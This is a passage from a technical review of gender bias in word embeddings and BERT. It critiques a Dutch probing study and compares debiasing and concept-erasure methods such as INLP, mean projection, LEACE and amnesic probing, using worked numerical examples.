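| Occupation word | Male after a male subject | Male after a female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Male-typed job, neutral form | 93% | 91% |
| Female-typed job, neutral form | 40% | 40% |
| Male-typed job, female form | – | 17% |
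| Female-typed job, female form | – | 3% |

The subject's gender makes almost no difference to how the neutral forms score. If *loodgieter* scores as male after every subject, it counts as right for all the men and wrong for all the women. The 93% for men and the 9% for women therefore reflect the same result, as do the 40% and the 60%.

The table also changes one of the paper's conclusions, because with neutral forms alone, a mismatch with the stereotype lowers accuracy nearly as much for women as for men. Women's accuracy falls from 60% to 9%, a drop of 51 points, compared with 53 for men. Klein and colleagues report a drop of only 32 points for women and infer that a mismatch disrupts the model more when the subject is male, but their average for women includes the female forms, which score as female almost regardless of the job.

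The small differences in the table mean little. The paper's significance tests treat the sentences as independent, but the sentences reuse the same few dozen occupations. The published list has 46 occupations, 19 of them male-typed, so if one of those 19 crossed the gender boundary, the top row would change by about five points.

The female forms are female by definition, so they can be used to check that the axis works for jobs at all. Most of them do score as female. The classifier can't have achieved this just by learning the endings of its training words. Of the 27 female-typed jobs on the list, 14 have a female form in *-ster*, such as *verpleegster* (female nurse), and none of the female training words ends that way. The model itself must have learned to place these forms near words like *moeder* (mother).

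### Whether a misplaced zero could explain the results

Klein and colleagues argue that stereotypes outweigh the context for neutral forms, and that the model tends to treat these forms as male. Both conclusions rely on the sign of w·x, so we need to know whether zero is the right boundary between male and female.

The score's zero point could be misplaced for two reasons. First, the score as written omits b, although the classifier includes it. Second, even with b restored, the boundary is halfway between female and male *person* words, and occupation words may lie elsewhere. The training vectors came from ordinary sentences in books and were mostly for relatives and titles, while the test vectors came from short template sentences and were all for jobs. If the average job vector lies further along w than the average person vector, every job's score shifts towards male for reasons unrelated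 to gender.

Suppose that each score is a sum of three parts:

score = shift common to all jobs + association of this job + effect of the subject

The female-typed jobs must lie further towards female than the male-typed ones, because a shift that adds the same amount to every job can't put *directeur* on one side and *verpleger* (nurse) on the other. A large shift towards male would explain why women in male-typed jobs score as male 91% of the time. But it would also make men in female-typed jobs score as male, which counts as accurate, so their accuracy should be close to 100%. It is 40%, because the word scores as female in the other 60% of these sentences despite the male subject.

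The conclusion about stereotypes therefore still holds, but the one about a male default is less secure because it depends on where zero is. If the scores of both groups of jobs follow normal distributions with the same spread, and about 92% of the male-typed group and 40% of the female-typed group score as male, the group averages are 1.66 standard deviations apart. Moving zero changes the percentages but not this gap.

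| Amount subtracted from every score | Male-typed jobs scoring male | Female-typed jobs scoring male |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 40% |
| 0.58 standard deviations | 80% | 20% |
| 1.16 standard deviations | 60% | 8% |

The two groups are symmetrical after the first correction, with no male default, but the same model seems to have a female default after the second. The difference between male-typed and female-typed jobs remains large in all three rows.

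We don't know which row is right. One way to find out would be to score Dutch words that never had a male meaning, such as *leerkracht* (teacher), which the study left out. If *leerkracht* also scored as male after both kinds of subject, the likely cause would be a misplaced zero point. If it scored near zero while *leraar*, the historically male word for a teacher, scored as male, the male score would come from the word itself.

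Even when an occupation word does lean male, the lean may not reflect a stereotype about jobs. Dutch writers can call a female teacher *lerares* or *leraar*, but a male teacher only *leraar*. The neutral form will therefore refer to men more often than the profession's make-up would suggest, and a model trained on Dutch books should learn this pattern. Klein and colleagues similarly say that the model reflects the structure of the language as well as the statistics of the text.

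### Comparing the same job after *he* and after *she*

A paired comparison avoids the problem of zero. For each job, we subtract its score after *she* from its score after *he*:

(w·x₁ + b) − (w·x₂ + b) = w·(x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ is the vector of *plumber* in "He is a plumber" and x₂ is its vector in "She is a plumber". The intercept, the shift common to all jobs and this job's own association cancel, leaving only the effect of the subject. Dividing this effect by the distance between the average female and male person words would show how large it is. A value of 1 would mean that changing the pronoun moves *plumber* as far along the axis as changing *mother* to *father* typically moves a vector.

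Signs alone can hide this effect, as two invented models show.

| | Plumber after he | Plumber after she | Nurse after he | Nurse after she |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

Both models match the subject in two of the four sentences, so their accuracy is 50%. But changing the pronoun moves every score in model A by 2 and leaves model B's scores unchanged. If we subtracted 2 from all of model A's scores, its accuracy would rise to 75%, while the paired differences would still be 2.

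Klein and colleagues don't report paired differences, but their percentages suggest that the Dutch model is closer to model B. Under the normal assumption used above, the difference between 93% and 91% corresponds to a little over a tenth of a standard deviation, and the two 40% figures correspond to no difference. Opposite effects in different jobs could still cancel out in these averages.

This supports the claim that context hardly moves the neutral forms along the chosen axis. The subject's gender could still affect the occupation word's vector in another direction, as it did in ELMo, where context had its own component. Zhao and colleagues tested ELMo for this by training an SVM with a curved boundary on the occupation words, labelled with the gender of the person in the sentence. It correctly classified 95.1% of the men and 80.6% of the women. The equivalent Dutch test would train a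 probe on occupation words after male and female subjects, then try it on occupations it hadn't seen. If the probe succeeded, the vectors would contain information about the subject's gender outside the original axis.

The model may also be able to predict later words without copying the subject's gender into the occupation word's vector. In *Zij is een loodgieter* (She is a plumber), the vector for *zij* can hold the gender, and the model can use that vector to predict a later pronoun. In that case, a male score for *loodgieter* does not mean that the model got the woman's gender wrong.

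Tests that compare a system's outputs on paired inputs don't depend on where the system stores gender. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) gave three English–Italian translation systems pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with *he*. For this pair, a system passed if it produced *la bibliotecaria* for *she* and *il bibliotecario* for *he*. OPUS-MT passed on 6% of pairs, NLLB-200 on 30% and mBART on 38%.

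OPUS-MT looks better on ordinary accuracy than when scored by pairs. It chose the right gender in 56% of the stereotypical sentences and 34% of the others, an average of 45%. A system that ignored the pronoun and always gave each job the same gender would average 50% but pass none of the pairs.

### How far the Dutch result reaches

The paper's title says that BERT "ignores explicit gender cues", but its authors make more cautious claims in the text. They say that their probes measure what the vectors contain, not how the model performs on any task. They also describe the effect of female suffixes as a correlation, because their single axis mixes word form with stereotype and they looked only at the last layer. They suggest that translation or dialogue systems may repeat stereotypes that the input contradicts, but they didn't test this.

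The result may not hold for other models either. The Dutch BERT was trained on 26 million words, far fewer than current language models are. An and colleagues found that context does move gender scores in their four larger models. They compared a first name's score before and after the prompt mentioned a job, with the word *person* as a baseline. Mentioning a stereotypically female or male job moved the name's score towards that gender.

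Larger models also use explicit cues when they write. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023), the models tested followed job stereotypes when a sentence had no cue to whom a pronoun referred. When a name like *Mary* or *John* made the answer clear, they matched the pronoun to the right person in 97% to 99% of cases, even though half of the sentences went against the job's stereotype.

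Longer passages are harder. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied sentences in which a technician has one pronoun and a customer mentioned later has another. The technician's earlier pronoun, the stereotype of the job and the most recent pronoun all influenced which pronoun the models chose next for the technician. The parts of the vectors that carried the first two influences overlapped heavily. In these models the stated gender and the stereotype compete, and a score on one axis may combine both.

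## Removing the gender direction and checking what remains

After each vector's component along the gender direction is subtracted, the classifier that found the direction can't tell the classes apart. Other classifiers often still can, because the rest of the vector also contains clues to gender. Researchers have responded by removing more directions, by choosing the direction better, and recently by removing patterns that no linear classifier can detect.

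### Projecting out one direction

To remove the direction w from a vector x, we subtract the part of x that lies along w:

x′ = x − ((w·x)/(w·w)) w

The projected vector x′ is the closest vector to x that satisfies w·x′ = 0. The classifier's score w·x′ + b then equals b for every word, so the classifier puts all the words in one class. The vectors with w·x = 0 make up the classifier's null space, so the method is called null-space projection.

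In the four-word example, the SVM's direction was w = (0.5, 0.5). For the male nurse at (3, −1), w·x is 1 and w·w is 0.5, so we remove this direction by subtracting 2w = (1, 1), which gives (2, −2). Removing the difference between the class means, (4, 0), instead sets the first number to zero.

| Word | Original | SVM direction removed | Mean difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| male engineer | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
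| male nurse | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, −1) |
| female nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| female engineer | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 1) |

After the SVM direction is removed, a new boundary can still classify 3 of the 4 words correctly by gender if it separates the male nurse from the other three. The removal loses as much information about occupation as about gender, because the male engineer and the female nurse now share a point.

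Removing the mean difference works better here. It moves the two engineers to one point and the two nurses to another, which keeps the occupations separate but leaves every classifier, linear or nonlinear, with exactly 2 of 4 right on gender.

### What one projection left in real embeddings

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed their ten-pair gender direction from the word2vec vector of every word that isn't gendered by definition. They also adjusted pairs like *he* and *she* so that each neutral word was equally close to both. They measured a word's bias by its projection on the gender direction, and by that measure the neutral words had none left.

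Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) tested whether a classifier could still recover gender from word vectors after debiasing. They used the embedding with its gender direction removed and a version of GloVe that Jieyu Zhao and others had trained in 2018 to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector, so that users could drop it. After excluding words gendered by definition, they took the 2,500 words that projected furthest toward *he* on the *he* minus *she* direction in the original embedding, and the 2,500 that projected furthest toward *she*. They trained an SVM with an RBF kernel on 1,000 of these words and tested it on the other 4,000.

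This kind of SVM has a curved boundary:

f(x) = sign(a₁y₁e^(−γ|x − x₁|²) + … + aₙyₙe^(−γ|x − xₙ|²) + b)

Each training word xᵢ counts toward its own class yᵢ with a weight aᵢ, and its influence decreases with distance from x at a rate set by the constant γ. The classifier will usually label a word male if it is surrounded by male-labelled words.

The SVM classified 88.88% of the new words correctly in the debiased word2vec embedding, compared with 98.25% before debiasing. In the gender-neutral GloVe embedding, it classified 96.53% correctly, compared with 98.65% in ordinary GloVe.

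The projection failed to hide gender because it hardly changes which words are close together. If u is the removed direction, scaled to length 1, the squared distance between words x and y shrinks by (u·x − u·y)². For *nurse* and *receptionist*, which both leaned female, the reduction is small, so they remain neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg also used a clustering algorithm to split the 1,000 most biased words into two groups without labels. The groups matched the original gender labels for 92.5% of the words in debiased word2vec and 85.6% in the gender-neutral GloVe.

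The labels came from the original projection, so the accuracies before debiasing are circular in the way described earlier, but the accuracies afterwards are better evidence. If the dimensions of an embedding varied independently, nothing left in a vector would predict its old projection, and the classifier would score about 50%. It scored 88.88%, so the rest of the vector does predict the old projection.

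It is less clear that the remaining signal is about gender. The most male-biased words include *training camp*, *knee surgery* and *teammates*, so a classifier could do well by recognising sports news. To check, we could label the words at each end of an unrelated direction, such as *table* minus *river*, remove that direction, and see whether an SVM still recovers the labels. Accuracy near 90% would suggest that much of the result comes from how embeddings are built in general. Gonen and Goldberg don't report a control like this. In word2vec, the direction used to label words also differed slightly from the one removed, so part of it may have survived.

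The results also depend on the exact procedure. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, repeated the SVM test after subtracting the gender component from all words, including those gendered by definition. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 70.2% for word2vec and from 97.8% to 75.7% for GloVe. They then tried a nonlinear version of the removal method, which did about as well with two kernels and worse with a third. They conclude that a linear subspace captures gender bias well, but acknowledge that their evidence shows only that this particular alternative brings no improvement. The linear version also missed something, since the SVM still reached 70% and 76% accuracy after the removal.

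### Why word pairs miss so much

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) defines a word as unbiased with respect to a pair such as male–female if its co-occurrence statistic is the same for both members. Word2vec and GloVe in effect compress a large table of these statistics. The paper shows that if an embedding reproduces the table exactly, removing every direction spanned by a set of pair differences makes all other words unbiased with respect to those pairs.

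The guarantee does not cover other word pairs. Removing *man* minus *woman* may leave a word biased with respect to *policeman* and *policewoman*, because the difference between those two can point in another direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this is one reason Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words by gender.

One possible fix is to remove more of the variation among the pairs. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) tried this on GloVe, word2vec and FastText, another static embedding, in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* The first principal component accounted for about 48% of the variance among the pair differences, and the first ten accounted for more than 93%. Removing the first alone brought the average projection of neutral words on the gender direction close to zero.

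Stereotyped associations, by contrast, weakened slowly and sometimes grew stronger again as Kresin and colleagues removed more components. They measured these associations with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which can test, for example, whether career words are closer to male names and family words to female names. As they removed more components, the vectors also moved further from their original positions and words lost more of their original neighbours. They conclude that the associations are spread over many dimensions and that removing more components damages the embedding.

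The loss of neighbours is an empirical finding, but some of the other results follow from the definitions. If the gender direction is the first component, removing that component makes every projection on it zero. Removing more components also can't reduce the distance a vector moves, because each one adds a non-negative term to the squared distance.

The WEAT results should be interpreted cautiously because the test depends heavily on the chosen words. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that with a single word in each set, the WEAT effect size always has the maximum magnitude of 2, however small the differences in similarity. In their examples, *door* is more male than *curtain* when the gender words are *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female when they are *man* and *woman*.

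Kresin and colleagues didn't train a classifier on what was left, but Ravfogel and colleagues had done so in an earlier experiment. After they removed the ten pair differences from the 2016 study, a linear classifier could still sort stereotyped GloVe words with 80.7% accuracy. When they instead removed directions learned from labelled words, accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds. The ten pairs evidently miss much of what distinguishes thousands of stereotyped words.

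### Repeating the projection

Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's null space.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new classifier beats always guessing the larger class, or for a fixed number of rounds.

The projected vectors have no component along the earlier directions, so each new direction is at right angles to all of them. After k rounds with two classes, the result is:

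x′ = x − (u₁·x)u₁ − … − (uₖ·x)uₖ

Here each u is one classifier's w, scaled to length 1. Each round removes one dimension. In the four-word example, the words lie on a single line after the first round. The second round removes that line and leaves all four words at (0, 0), which erases all other information along with gender.

An embedding with 300 dimensions can lose more of them. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on the male-biased, female-biased and neutral GloVe words described earlier. Because there are three classes of words, each round can remove up to three dimensions. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

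The same vectors gave very different results with other tests:

- A neural network with one hidden layer still classified 85.0% of the words correctly.
- An SVM with an RBF kernel, the classifier that had exposed the earlier methods, did no better than chance.
- The clusters disappeared. Their overlap with the gender labels fell from 100% to 0.31%.
- Each profession's original gender score still had a correlation of 0.734 with the share of its 100 nearest neighbours that had originally leaned towards one gender. Before INLP the correlation was 0.852.

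One of the two non-linear classifiers reaches 85% accuracy on new words, so the vectors must still hold information about the labels. The other, which uses an RBF kernel, fails, possibly because of its settings. With a very small γ, for example, its boundary is almost flat, so it has the same weakness as a linear classifier.

The neighbour correlation is harder to interpret. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that *chemist* may still count as male after INLP because it is close to other scientific professions that originally leaned male. A useful embedding should keep it close to those professions, so the correlation can't fall to zero unless the embedding loses meaning. The value of 0.734 therefore isn't purely a sign of failure.

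### One mean projection instead of many rounds

INLP needs many rounds partly because removing each SVM direction still leaves a difference between the class means. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment but removed that difference with a single projection. This lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on the two genders to 50.6%, which took INLP 14 rounds. With neutral words as a third class, two mean projections did about as well as 12 rounds of INLP.

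| Removal method | Linear classifier | RBF-kernel SVM | Small neural network | Neighbour correlation for professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 method, word2vec | – | 88.9% | – | 0.606 |
| Gender-neutral GloVe | – | 96.5% | – | 0.792 |
| INLP, 35 rounds, GloVe | 49.3% | chance | 85.0% | 0.734 |
| Mean projection, GloVe | 50.6% | – | 81.6% | 0.745 |

The first two rows use different words and embeddings from the last two, so only the last two are directly comparable. Those two suggest that a neural network can recover at least as much gender information after the extra rounds of INLP as after one mean projection.

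INLP's extra rounds change the embedding more than the mean projection does. Of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), INLP replaced 43 and the mean projection replaced 8.

Some of INLP's changes looked like improvements. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the embedding's correlation with the ratings rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after INLP, but only to 0.385 after the mean projection. One possible explanation was that INLP had removed more gender information than the mean projection, and that this information might have been distorting the similarities. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by projecting along random directions instead, in 500 runs of each version.

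| Projections applied | Average SimLex-999 correlation |
|---|---|
| 35 random | 0.447 |
| 1 mean, then 34 random | 0.478 |
| 8 INLP, then 27 random | 0.486 |
| 35 INLP | 0.489 |

Random projections alone produced nearly two thirds of the gain. Once a linear classifier could no longer predict gender, removing random directions worked about as well as removing the ones INLP found. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having fewer dimensions.

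INLP's WEAT scores also looked better than the mean projection's. On one of the three tests, INLP scored 0.008 and the mean projection 0.173, where 0 means no association. Random projections after the mean projection again matched INLP's score on average. Random projections alone didn't help, and usually raised the scores slightly. Removing gender was necessary for the improvement, but INLP's later rounds helped no more than random projections did.

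### When no linear classifier can succeed

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean vector, so one mean projection is enough.

The proof covers classifiers trained with a convex loss, including SVMs and logistic regression. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and it is convex if the average penalty for a group of scores is never lower than the penalty for their average. If the female and male vectors have the same mean, any w and b give both classes the same average score. Replacing every score with this average can't raise the loss, so a constant guess is at least as good as any linear classifier. If the means differ, logistic regression can reach a lower loss than a constant guess by giving some weight to the difference.

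Many projections make the means equal. LEACE, the method in the paper, is the one that moves the vectors least on average. For two classes:

x′ = x − ((v·(x − μ))/(v·δ)) δ, where v = Σ⁻¹δ

Here δ is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the vectors' dimensions vary together. v is the direction LDA finds. LEACE measures gender along LDA's direction and subtracts it along the mean difference. If every dimension varies equally and independently, the two directions coincide and LEACE becomes a mean projection.

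LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP when there are more classes. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information, which has 18 classes, from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the information partly readable.

The theorem doesn't limit accuracy, however, as the unbalanced version of the four-word example, with the stereotypical words tripled, shows. The mean difference is (3, 1), v is (1, 1), and LEACE moves the words to these positions:

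| Word | Copies | Position after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| female engineer | 1 | (−1.5, 1.5) |
| male engineer | 3 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| female nurse | 3 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| male nurse | 1 | (1.5, −1.5) |

Both classes now average (0, 0), and logistic regression would give every word a 50% probability of being male. But a boundary at zero on the first axis, with *male* on the negative side, classifies six of the eight words correctly. It separates engineers from nurses, and most of these engineers are men. A curved boundary could classify all eight words correctly.

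A linear classifier can also still predict gender within each occupation, since a flat boundary can separate the male engineers from the female one. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a classifier trained only on the nurses can succeed even when one trained on the whole data set fails. To prevent this, they train each INLP classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

Once a projection has made the class means of the training words equal, no flat boundary can put all the male words on one side and all the female words on the other, because it would also put the means on opposite sides. This is true even in a space with far more dimensions than words. New words may still be separable, because the projection used an estimate of the true mean difference, which is less accurate when the sample is small.

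We can work out how much survives under the assumption used earlier, that every dimension has the same random variation. With n training words, d dimensions and class centres 2m standard deviations apart, the share of the true gap that remains is roughly:

√((d/n)/(m² + d/n))

For m = 1, the share is 93% with 120 words in 768 dimensions and 14% with 15,000 words in 300 dimensions. A researcher with a short word list could therefore see accuracy on the training words collapse after removing almost none of the gender difference. To check whether this has happened, they need to train and test a new classifier on words not used to estimate the direction.

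### Erasing what non-linear classifiers can find

Making the means equal still leaves differences in spread and shape, which neural networks can use to predict gender. Some of these differences can be removed by giving each vector extra features, such as the products of its numbers, and then erasing gender linearly in this larger space. Kernel methods do this without computing the extra features explicitly. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in the chosen features. A classifier that combines those features non-linearly may still predict gender.

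A stricter approach makes the whole distribution of female vectors match that of male vectors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) looks for a projection that does this, using a measure that is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The projection is still linear, but it can prevent non-linear classifiers from recovering gender by removing more dimensions. In the unbalanced example after LEACE, the men are at −0.5 and 1.5 on the first axis and the women at −1.5 and 0.5. Making these distributions match would require removing the last remaining dimension, which would also remove the information about occupation.

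Recent non-linear methods lose less of the other information in the vectors. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress a vector and another to rebuild it from the compressed version plus a gender label. Because the label supplies the gender, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it, and a training penalty reduces how much it does. On BERT vectors of short biographies, this lowered gender accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance, while a classifier could still identify the person's profession 74% of the time. At the same level of gender accuracy, the method of Akbari and colleagues kept profession accuracy at 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels during removal.

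On vectors from a small Llama model, the new method erased gender less completely, with corresponding figures of about 63% for gender and 81% for profession. The paper proves that the method removes all information about gender and keeps everything else when the compressed version is fully independent of gender and the rebuilding is perfect, but training on a finite sample doesn't guarantee either condition.

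The proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping, but gender is usually not independent of profession. In the unbalanced example, occupation alone predicts gender for six of the eight words, so no method can preserve occupation perfectly and also reduce gender accuracy to chance.

### What a failed classifier establishes

When one classifier fails, another may still succeed on the same vectors, as the neural network did after INLP. Showing that gender is gone would require showing that the female and male distributions are identical, and failed classifiers can't establish that, however many there are. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is infeasible to block every non-linear classifier and keep the rest of the information without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. They note that, in the worst case, gender could be present in encrypted form.

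A linear classifier's failure to recover gender is most useful when the next step is also linear, for example when a company trains a logistic regression on fixed embeddings to sort job applications. If the mean embeddings for women and men are equal, the regression's average logit will be the same for both groups, whatever its weights.

Equal average scores can still lead to unequal decisions. Suppose a linear system scores each of the eight words in the unbalanced example by its first number after LEACE and accepts those above zero. Women and men both average zero, but the system accepts three of the four women and one of the four men.

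## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A model's vectors can encode gender even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a simple model takes the vectors from the four-word example and outputs the second number of each, so that a positive output means *engineer* and a negative one means *nurse*. The first number, gender, has no effect on the output, but a linear SVM trained on the same vectors still classifies all four words correctly by gender.

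The SVM can't show that gender has no effect on the output, because it is trained only on the vectors and the gender labels. A second model could have the same vectors but output the first number, so that its output depended entirely on gender. The SVM and its accuracy would be the same for both models. To tell the models apart, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the outputs change.

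### Gender that doesn't reach the output

At a language model's last layer, a calculation can replace the experiment. The model scores each possible next word by multiplying its final vector h by that word's own list of weights and adding a constant. Its preference for *she* over *he* is therefore:

(w_she − w_he)·h + constant

If we add c times a gender direction u to h, the preference changes by c times u·(w_she − w_he). A direction at right angles to w_she − w_he can't affect the choice between the two pronouns, even if a probe classifies gender accurately along it. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) move vectors along this difference of weights to change a model's next word, for example from *he* to *she* after "John walked because". They avoid probes because a probe's boundary may not match how the model stores and uses a property.

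No short formula describes the processing that follows earlier layers, so experiments are needed to test whether the model uses a direction found there. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a model in which a probe can detect the moral framing of a prompt, but the framing has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. The framing's direction is nearly at right angles to the one that determines those verdicts.

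A probe can also rely on a mixture of information that the model uses and information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a true–false probe for Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector down into many simpler features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers flipped up to 27% of the answers. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The rankings of features by importance to the probe and to the model overlapped by only about 12%.

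### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed a general test in *Amnesic Probing*:

1. Train a probe to confirm that the property is readable.
2. Remove the property from the vectors with INLP, the repeated projection described in the previous section.
3. Run the rest of the model on the altered vectors and measure how much worse it performs.
4. Repeat the test with the same number of random directions. If they do as much damage, there is no evidence that the model uses the property.
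5. Add the correct labels to the altered vectors, retrain the output layer, and check whether performance recovers. If it doesn't, the projection removed more than the property.

They tested this on six grammatical properties in BERT's last layer, using word prediction as the task. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | With random directions removed |
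|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Fine part of speech | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entities | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Phrase starts | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Phrase ends | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't need to predict words. The probe was 85% accurate at detecting where phrases start, compared with 59% for always guessing the larger class, but removing this information did not worsen word prediction.

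Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance, measured by the drop in word-prediction accuracy when the property is removed (the rank correlation is below 0.1 in absolute value). This finding is fragile, because with six properties a correlation would have to be about 0.89 or more to be statistically significant. The drops also follow exactly the same order as the number of directions removed, so they partly measure how much of the 768-dimensional space was removed. If we instead measure importance by how far accuracy falls below the random control, the rank correlation with probe accuracy rises to about 0.58.

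A model may use a property even if removing it leaves the output unchanged. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer made no difference, but removing them from some of its middle layers lowered its accuracy at guessing hidden words. Later layers can also restore what a projection removed. When BERT could see the words, removing part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. Barez and colleagues add that a model may hold the same information in several places. If the vectors for *Mary* and *her* both carry gender, removing it from one of them may leave the next pronoun unchanged.

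### Removing gender from a small English model

Van der Wal and colleagues applied this kind of test to gender. They ran up to ten rounds of INLP on their LSTM's input embeddings, then repeated the sentence measure described earlier, which compares a sentence about a janitor with the same sentence about a man and about a woman.

In the fully trained model, the average bias on this measure fell to just above 0.01. Three rounds of removal greatly reduced the bias with little loss in language modelling, but from the fourth round the model became noticeably worse at predicting the next word. Removal worked less well on a copy of the model from the end of the first epoch, probably because training had not yet concentrated gender in so few dimensions.

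Three rounds of INLP barely affected word prediction, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the fall in bias. The model's last-layer vectors therefore do depend on the directions that INLP removed. It is less clear that the model had been using the gender associations of *janitor* or *nurse*, because INLP also changed the vectors of *man* and *woman*. That change makes the sentence about a man more like the sentence about a woman, so the difference between their similarities to the janitor sentence tends to shrink whatever happens to *janitor*. If *man* and *woman* had identical vectors, every occupation would score exactly zero. Removing the directions from the occupation words alone would separate the effect of changing those words from the effect of changing *man* and *woman*.

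The team also tracked four occupations with a female bias, such as *nurse*, and four with a male bias, such as *mechanic*. In the input embeddings, one round of INLP sharply reduced the female bias but increased the male one. On the sentence measure, the same round mainly reduced the male bias, and both biases fell only after more than two rounds. The team has no satisfying explanation for this reversal. A shift in the zero point could explain the result in the input embeddings, because moving every score towards male makes female scores smaller and male scores larger.

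### When removal damages other information

Amnesic probing assumes that the removed directions contain the property and little else. Kumar and colleagues challenge this in their Theorem 3.2, which builds on their Lemma 3.1. Under the lemma's conditions, a gender classifier's direction tilts towards occupation. The first round of INLP then mixes gender and occupation, and later rounds can't undo the mixing. Each further round that finds a new direction makes the vectors shorter, so enough rounds can erase everything.

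The model that outputs only occupation shows the problem.

| Word | Original output | SVM direction removed | Mean difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| male engineer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| male nurse | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| female nurse | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| female engineer | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Removing the SVM direction lowers the male engineer's output from 1 to 0, and the model can no longer classify two of the four words. Someone using amnesic probing would conclude that the model used gender, although gender had no effect on its output. Moving a vector along the SVM direction changes the output, so the model does use the direction in that sense, but the change comes entirely from the direction's occupation component.

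The removal also makes a fair model unfair. Afterward, the output equals half the word's occupation number minus half its gender number. The two engineers used to get the same output, but now the man gets 0 and the woman gets 2.

Kumar and colleagues found similar damage in real text. They trained classifiers only on examples that shared one value of a sensitive property, so that the classifiers had no reason to use it, and then applied INLP. One classifier detected whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the property to remove was the author's gender. INLP should not have affected this classifier, but its accuracy eventually fell below 60%. In an artificial data set, the task was to detect number words and the property to remove was sentence length. When the two labels matched in 80% of the examples, INLP made the classifier depend on length. By the round in which accuracy began to drop,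 changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

### Which controls help

Removing random directions as a control doesn't answer this objection. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to both gender and occupation, and removing it lowers the male engineer's output from 1 to about 0.999 on average. Removing the SVM direction changes the output far more, so this control would support the false conclusion. A stricter control would remove a direction along which the vectors vary as much as they do along the gender direction.

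Restoring the labels doesn't answer the question either. If we give the damaged model an extra number, 1 for male words and −1 for female ones, and let it add this to its output, the outputs become 1, −1, −1 and 1 again. They recover fully because the SVM gave both male words one score and both female words another, so the gender label contains exactly the information the projection removed. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can use restored labels to make up for the loss of unrelated information.

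This affects how we should read a more recent comparison. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment for three of the properties, with these results for word prediction:

| Property | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | Mean projection | Random, same number as mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
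| Dependency labels | 9% | 5% | 79% | 94% |
| Fine part of speech | 15% | 5% | 65% | 94% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73% | 90% | 87% | 94% |

INLP did less damage than random removal for two of the three properties. For dependency labels, the comparison was almost meaningless, because removing 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space leaves nothing. Mean projection removed 12 to 45 directions and always did more damage than random removal. LEACE passed the same control, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back to about 97% with either method. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues take this as evidence that the missing property caused the drop. In the four-word example, however, a direction that removes the wrong information passes both controls, so their result is good evidence against random damage but weaker evidence against tilt.

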